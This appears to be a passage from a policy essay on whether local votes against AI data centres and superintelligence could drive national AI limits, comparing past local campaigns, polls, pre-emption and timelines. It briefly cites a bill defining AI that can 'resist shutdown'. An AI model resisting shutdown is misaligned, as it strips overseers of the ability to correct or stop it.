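|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomington's resolution | AI that surpasses people in all domains | Asks Congress to halt development | Passed 9–0, signed |
| Bloomington's ordinance | AI that vastly outperforms any human and improves itself | Bans distribution and deployment in the city | Passed 7–0, vetoed |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Systems trained with more than 10^25 operations | Halts development until federal review exists | In committee |
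| Sanders–Casar ban | AI that can surpass human cognition and resist shutdown | Bans development permanently | In committee |

The pause has a much clearer boundary than anything in Bloomington's texts. An operation is a single calculation by a computer chip, and a developer can work out the total before training begins. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Because the threshold measures computation rather than ability, a more efficient developer might build a dangerous system without crossing it. But a regulator could check the number without defining intelligence.

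The permanent ban still faces the problem of defining superintelligence. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that no technical, scientific or legal test exists for when a model has become superintelligent, and that a broad ban would therefore stop all improvement of AI models. He also thinks China would ignore such a rule and pull ahead. The objection about definition applies to Bloomington as well. The objection about China is an argument for the international agreements that Bloomington's council asked for, though Raus sees little promise in those either.

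Bloomington's definition also differs from the bill's. An AI that outperformed everyone and improved itself, but shut down whenever its operators told it to, would fall under the city's ban and perhaps not the federal one. If hundreds of cities each wrote their own definition, they would not quite be "saying the same thing", and members of Congress could choose the mildest version, as Vermont's legislators did when they began with seed labels.

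Bloomington's ordinance cannot have prompted the bill, because the bill came two months earlier. The June resolution could in principle have done so, but the council sent it to Indiana's members of Congress, not to Sanders or Casar. Sanders had also proposed a national pause on building data centres before the first widely reported local vote on them, in April. According to Common Dreams, he defended the new bill by pointing to warnings from inside the industry. That week a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Sanders could also cite a poll in which 68 per cent of likely voters supported the proposal, which is far better evidence of national opinion than one council's vote.

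Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence after her party won both houses of Congress in November. Landes presents Ansari's demands as a challenge to the White House's reliance on voluntary commitments from companies. The new majorities are a more obvious reason for her timing than anything in Bloomington. Landes also warns against treating the data centre votes as support for her plan, because voters were mainly worried about bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

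Some politicians nevertheless try to connect opposition to data centres with limits on AI development. William Lawrence won the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in Michigan partly by appealing to fears about data centres, then called for a pause on both their construction and the development of AI models. His case suggests that local anger about data centres can help a candidate who also wants to limit AI. But in a video quoted by Common Dreams, he said that only the federal government had the power to intervene.

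In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI backed a similar proposal by Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, according to Raus. A campaign with a legislator willing to sponsor its bill does not need local votes to bring the subject before a national parliament, though it may still need them to persuade other legislators.

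## The conditions for national influence, and whether limits on AI development meet them

Local votes on national questions have led to very different results, and comparing the cases suggests some reasons. Times in this table run from the first local vote in each campaign.

| Votes | Demand | Site control | National sponsor | What the government did | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Freeze, 1980–82 | Halt American and Soviet nuclear weapons production | None | Democrats | House passed a weakened resolution; a treaty later abolished one class of missiles | 30 months; 85 months |
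| Maki, 1996 | No reactor in the town | Town land | None in government | Kept its nuclear policy, but the company cancelled the plant | 7 years |
| Buan, 2004 | No nuclear waste site | None | None in government | Dropped the site | About a year at most |
| Samcheok and Yeongdeok, 2014–15 | No reactors | None | Moon Jae-in's party | Cancelled the reactors; chose Yeongdeok again in 2026 | About 3 years |
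| Gongliao, 1994 | No fourth nuclear plant | Permits only | DPP | Halted the plant briefly in 2000, mothballed it in 2014 | 6 years; 20 years |
| Vermont, 2000–05 | Labels and a moratorium on engineered crops | None | Mainly state politicians | Required weaker labels, no moratorium | 16 years |
| Vietnam, 1966–68 | Withdraw troops | None | Anti-war Democrats | Withdrew after years more of war | About 6 years |
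| Iraq, 2006 | Withdraw troops | None | Democrats | Sent more troops, then agreed to leave by the end of 2011 | Under 3 years to the agreement |
| Campaign money, from 2012 | Amend the Constitution | None | Democrats | Senate vote failed | Not achieved |
| Okinawa, 2019 | No landfill for a new base | Permits the state could take over | None in government | Overrode the governor | Not achieved |
| Strathclyde, 1994 | Keep water local and public | None | None in government | Took water from the councils but kept it public | Decided before the vote |
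| AI data centres, 2026 | Limit local building | Zoning | Some Democrats, for a national pause | No national limit so far | Under a year so far |

Six conditions help explain these results: site control, a simple question, support across parties, a sponsor who can govern, votes in varied places, and enough time. None guarantees success, and with so few cases, the list is partly a judgement about which differences mattered.

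### Site control

Maki could stop a reactor because the company needed land that the town owned. Okinawa's governor could refuse a landfill permit, but the state had only delegated that power to him and took it back. A town facing a proposal for a data centre is closer to Maki's position, but it has almost no such control over AI development in general.

Companies train their largest models in huge data centres. Local groups have challenged the pollution from one of the best known, xAI's in Memphis, Tennessee, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). A town can refuse a new data centre, but developers also need chips, engineers and money. PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, a strategy page from a group that wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, identifies the chip supply chain as a source of leverage. It says that Nvidia designs virtually all the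 chips used for training, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds the machines that TSMC uses. This overstates Nvidia's position, since Google trains its models on chips it designs itself. But TSMC and ASML would be very hard to replace, and no American town has any control over them.

Local votes also affect future sites much more than existing ones. After the midterms, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45 per cent of planned American data centre capacity, according to International Business Times Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Delays on that scale could slow the training of larger models. State governments would probably have to impose them, though, and companies could still build in other states, on federal land or abroad.

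The limits that towns have chosen, often a cap of 25 megawatts, are poorly suited to AI development because they don't separate dangerous AI from ordinary AI. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, 25 megawatts can run nearly 17,000 chips. At 400 trillion operations a second each, those chips would take about 17 days to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the Sanders–Casar bill would pause development. A town could therefore adopt the cap and still host training that the bill would forbid. The cap would still inconvenience the leading companies, which want much bigger sites.

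A state can withhold more than a town can. California is home to most of the largest AI companies, and its voters can pass binding laws by initiative. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, describe an initiative that OpenAI proposed on safety controls for companion chatbots. Supporters needed 546,651 signatures in six months to get it onto the ballot. Californians have proposed 2,152 initiatives since 1911, of which 401 reached the ballot and about 140, or one in fifteen of those proposed, passed. They also write that direct democracy has hardly ever dealt with technologies such as nuclear weapons and energy, but this overlooks the Nuclear Freeze votes and the votes in East Asia.

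In March 2026, two members of Congress, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, proposed a data centre moratorium that would make construction conditional on federal laws regulating AI, its energy costs and its environmental effects (Mollenkamp, *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*). Companies would have a reason to accept limits on AI in exchange for permission to build. This is the most direct link anyone has proposed between building sites and AI development, but it requires an act of Congress, so towns cannot adopt it themselves.

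### Federal attempts to cancel state and local rules

If a state or town found a way to restrict AI companies, the federal government might override it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But that December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

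The White House then asked in March 2026 for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed treating state laws like Colorado's as already overridden where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state's law.

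Even if Butler is right, pressure from Washington may work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, and EPIC says the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

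The main House bill on the subject, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The original version would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the midterms, one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, began rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. The other sponsor, a Republican, has not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

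An advisory vote has no legal force, so there is nothing for Congress to cancel. Zoning votes also look fairly safe from this bill, which covers obligations on AI developers and preserves laws that apply to everyone. A binding local ban on a type of AI, like the one Bloomington's mayor vetoed, would be a much more obvious target for a lawsuit.

Pre-emption can also help campaigners. Food companies accepted mandatory federal labels to get rid of Vermont's, and technology companies now have a similar reason to bargain. CCIA, an industry trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December that pre-emption "for its own sake" was not the objective and that companies wanted a consistent national approach. He might accept a fairly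 strict federal law to get one. But his reason to do so comes from the 131 binding laws, and a hundred advisory votes would add very little to it.

### A simple question that asks for one national act

The Freeze made a single demand that fit easily on a ballot. Vermont's resolutions on engineered crops combined several demands, and legislators began with the mildest. A campaign to limit AI could also ask a simple question, but polls from autumn 2026 suggest that voters' answers would depend heavily on the alternatives offered.

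Common Dreams reported a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, on the Sanders–Casar proposal. Quinnipiac University Poll offered people four options in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and El Balad reported the full results. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents a survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) describes a study of voters' views on superintelligence.

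| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, over 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, adults | What AI companies should do about the pace of development | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down; 14% keep the current pace; 5% speed up |
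| AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Study that Mousicos describes, voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | More than half opposed |

Support for stopping falls from 68 per cent in the Data for Progress poll to 30 per cent when people can choose to slow down instead. If the two samples are comparable, at least 38 per cent of people would support the bill when asked about it alone but prefer something short of a stop when given the choice. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Data for Progress asked about the pause and the ban together, so its 68 per cent doesn't show how many people want each.

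Campaigners could follow the polls and ask voters whether AI development should slow down. That question would probably win more votes, but slowing down isn't a single national act, and any government could claim to have done it. A pause on development above a fixed amount of computation is a much clearer demand but appears to be less popular. Harold Willens faced a similar choice over California's nuclear freeze question in 1982 and chose the popular wording.

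### The need for an agreement with China

A single country can't stop AI development worldwide, so PauseAI wants an international treaty or a halt in the chip supply chain. It says "we should not expect a local pause" because companies and countries are racing one another. The sponsors of a bill to ban artificial superintelligence partly agree, since their bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against it, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

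Opponents cite the same race as an argument against any pause. Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Some Democrats agree. BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* reports that Senator John Fetterman called the data centre moratorium "China First".

Freeze campaigners met the equivalent objection by asking for a "mutual, verifiable" halt. That wording did well on ballots, but most Americans opposed a freeze that would leave the Soviets ahead. Opinion on AI may be just as conditional. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81 per cent put safety ahead of leading the race to innovate, yet 69 per cent thought it important to keep competing with China. Those answers are consistent if people want safety rules that leave the United States ahead. A legislator can learn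 little from them about what the public would want if China refused to stop.

A ballot question asking the president to negotiate a mutual pause would therefore be honest and probably popular, but it would share the Freeze's main weakness. Members of Congress could support it while voting for everything the companies wanted in the meantime.

### Support across parties

Cross-party support matters more for AI in the next two years than it did in some of the other cases, because Trump can veto any bill. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a pause, an override would need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators, even with every Democrat in favour. The campaign for an amendment on political spending also had Democratic support, but it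 failed because too few Republicans backed it.

Republican voters seem more open to limits on AI than Republican politicians. In the Data for Progress poll, 63 per cent of them supported the pause and ban, compared with 72 per cent of Democrats. AP-NORC found a wider gap, with 54 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats saying that AI is developing too quickly. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither, and those who chose a party split almost evenly.

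Some Republican officials have already departed from the White House's position on AI. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has supported limits on some uses of AI and measures to control data centres, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House helped to stop, later beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Voters may have had other reasons for choosing him, but opposing the White House on AI didn't stop him from winning. In Congress, a Republican is one of three chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation.

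None of these Republicans has proposed pausing AI development. In the 99 to 1 Senate vote, nearly every senator was willing to leave states free to regulate AI, without having to say what the rules should be. Leaders of both parties in the House also support tighter controls on selling AI chips to China. If those controls worked, they could make an American slowdown less risky, but most politicians support them as a way to stay ahead of China.

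### A sponsor who can govern

A political sponsor helps only if they win office with enough power to act. A sympathetic president was enough to stop reactors in South Korea, but not in Taiwan, where parliament opposed the president. In the United States, the Freeze's candidate, Walter Mondale, lost to Reagan.

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Few of the Democrats who might run for president in 2028 had joined him in asking for a pause when Axios asked them in August (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill on data centres and declined to comment on halting the technology. Representative Ro Khanna said he supported a pause on data centre construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and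 Wisconsin.

Both are among the national candidates most likely to sponsor limits on AI, and both answered a question about AI by talking about data centres. They may think that construction is the easier place to start. But a candidate can now satisfy many worried voters without taking a position on AI development, and the success of the local votes makes that easier.

Democratic leaders in Congress have not committed either. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would reduce their own power. The party seems likely to start with investigations. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build better AI. That would be a real change, but it would not stop anyone from doing so. If the bill passes, many members will be able to say they have dealt with the problem, much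 as House members could vote for the amended freeze and then fund the MX missile.

Campaign money has made it less risky to oppose the industry. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report based on a Politico investigation, says that groups in favour of regulation spent $44.4 million on the midterms, while supporters of the industry spent $27.9 million. Some of the pro-regulation money came from Anthropic, an AI company. The side that spent more did not always win. Alex Bores, the pro-regulation groups' leading candidate in New York, lost a Democratic primary in June even though those groups spent $19 million and the other side spent $8 million.

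According to Ynet, the regulation groups did well partly because they turned an abstract fear of human extinction into everyday worries about jobs, children and data centres. No Democratic campaign advertisements mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this election cycle. The new members who ran those advertisements have made promises to their voters about electricity bills, but most have made none about superintelligence.

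### Votes in enough varied places

With the ratios from the opening example (1.36 for a friendly town and 20 for a hostile one), it would take about ten friendly towns to provide as much evidence of national opinion as one hostile town, even if their results were independent. The Iraq campaign in Wisconsin provided better evidence than most because it won in places that had voted for Bush.

Data centre opponents have won in Republican counties, in a Los Angeles suburb and in small towns in Maine, although more than half of November's measures were in Ohio. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) quotes a professor at Ohio Northern University whose poll found little difference between the state's cities, suburbs and farming areas. Support from such varied places would be very useful to campaigners for limits on AI if the voters had been thinking about AI development.

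Local votes against data centres mostly weren't votes against AI itself. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* describes a survey in which 14 per cent of people gave a negative view of AI itself as their top concern about data centres, while more named water or energy. Voters who reject a data centre for those reasons might welcome one that used less water or energy.

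The two concerns do overlap, though. In Quinnipiac's September polling, 72 per cent of voters opposed a data centre in their community and 77 per cent of adults favoured stopping or slowing AI development. If the two groups are comparable, at least 49 per cent of people hold both views (0.72 + 0.77 − 1). Someone who collects signatures against a data centre will therefore meet many people who would also sign a petition about AI. But those people may not care enough about AI to campaign on it, and they may not share Sanders's fears. In the same month, 52 per cent of adults told Quinnipiac they worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

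No American town appears to have held a popular vote on limiting AI development itself. Illinois would probably be the best place to hold the first one, because petitioners there have a firm right to bring a question to a vote and the state has both conservative farming counties and liberal suburbs.

Campaigners who want to influence sceptical legislators should begin in towns where they might lose the vote. A town where a data centre pays much of the local tax would be an especially good test, because its voters could lose that revenue in a pause. Harwood, North Dakota, voted against even an extra review of data centre projects. If a town like Harwood voted for a pause on AI development, members of Congress would have a much better reason to pay attention than if another university town did.

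### Time

The Nuclear Freeze campaign won its first referenda in November 1980. The House passed a freeze resolution 30 months after those votes, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty 85 months after them. Nuclear weapons changed fairly slowly, so a freeze in 1987 would still have covered mostly the same kinds of weapons as one in 1980.

AI is changing much faster. Researchers measure progress partly by the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system can complete. Several estimates from 2026, including ones by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, suggest that this length doubles about every four months. In 30 months it would double seven or eight times:

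30 / 4 = 7.5 doublings, and 2^7.5 ≈ 181

If the length of the tasks AI can do doubled every four months, a system that could do one day's work at the start of a campaign could do about 181 working days' worth, or more than eight months, by the time the House passed a nonbinding resolution 30 months later. The trend should not be extended to 85 months, where it would give more than 21 doublings, a factor of about two and a half million. The 30-month figure is also uncertain, but even if each doubling took eight months, tasks would become about 13 times longer. Longer tasks do not necessarily mean greater danger, but a campaign that wants to act before AI can do months of work alone has good reason to worry about how much time it has.

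Vermont's next town meetings are in March 2027. If a campaign won its first votes there and then moved at the same pace as the Freeze, the House would pass its resolution in September 2029, and any treaty would come in spring 2034. That is a long time in AI development. Fiefia said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" about a proposal to block state AI laws for that long.

Campaigners can reply that the Freeze had to build support from very little, whereas most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. Local campaigns can also spread more quickly now. The data centre votes reached ten states within seven months of Port Washington's, while the Freeze took two years to go from its first ballots to its statewide votes. Sanders and Casar also already have a bill in Congress, before any town has voted on one.

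Existing public support helps less once a campaign reaches Washington. Most Americans already favoured a mutual freeze in April 1982, but the House took another 13 months to pass a weakened resolution. If the House took as long after the announcement of the Sanders–Casar bill, it would vote around October 2027, after another three doublings.

A binding law would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. His term ends in January 2029, a little over 26 months after the midterms. If he keeps his position and Republicans in Congress support him, early public support won't bring about a pause before that date, however strong it is. By then, AI could be handling tasks almost a hundred times longer than in November 2026. So the reply is right about the local stage of a campaign but probably wrong about the national one. Humans in Control, a group founded in January 2026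 to build grassroots support for AI safeguards, is planning on roughly this schedule and hopes to influence the 2028 election so that the winner takes executive action early in 2029.

An accident or a scare could make a government act sooner. South Korea offered residents a final say on waste sites less than five months after the Buan protests began, and Fukushima quickly changed nuclear policy in several countries. AI companies could also prompt earlier action, since some of their leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Local votes would cause neither a scare nor pressure from the companies, but a campaign that already had volunteers and a clear demand could take better advantage of either.

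### Whether local votes would help campaigners for AI limits

There is a case for holding such votes even if a town can't stop an AI company. Humans in Control argues that the main obstacle to AI safeguards is a lack of political will, and that organised volunteers can help create it. A petition drive seems well suited to this, since Freeze organisers used theirs to find volunteers. A petition signed by 2,000 constituents would also show a congressman that people in his district care about superintelligence.

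However, neither group lists local referendums among its methods. PauseAI protests, lobbies, informs the public and recruits members. Humans in Control trains volunteers, gives public presentations and plans to question presidential candidates, focusing on states that vote early in the primaries. The group doesn't think grassroots pressure alone can produce an international agreement, and it admits that people may care about present harms from AI without wanting to organise against larger ones.

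Critics of local votes mainly argue that campaigners would be spending their effort on symbols, that local action invites pre-emption, and that the votes people actually hold focus attention on electricity bills.

The complaint that these votes are only symbolic is strongest when a campaign treats the vote as its goal and builds no lasting network, as one activist said of California's freeze campaign. A list of people who will write to Congress is worth much more to a campaign than a larger majority. Campaigners can limit this problem by choosing ballot questions and places that help them recruit supporters, and by keeping costs low.

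Pre-emption is a poor argument against advisory votes but a better one against local bans on particular kinds of AI, which could provoke a lawsuit or a federal law while having little effect on AI companies.

The point about electricity bills is the most serious. In March 2026 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a White House pledge to build their own energy infrastructure and keep the costs off household bills. If they keep the pledge, they will have answered the complaint voters raise most often, and can still develop AI as fast as before. South Korea's government overcame opposition to nuclear waste with a better offer, and AI companies have far more money to offer. A movement that recruits people over their electricity bills could lose many of them if the companies cover those costs.

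That is a reason to ask voters about AI itself, even though fewer would support a clear limit on it than would vote against a data centre. If a town votes 55 to 45 for a mutual pause, cheaper electricity doesn't address its concern. Campaigners could also test fairly cheaply whether such votes build a lasting organisation. They could pick forty similar Illinois towns, randomly choose twenty for a petition drive, hold only public talks in the rest, and count the active volunteers in each group a year later.
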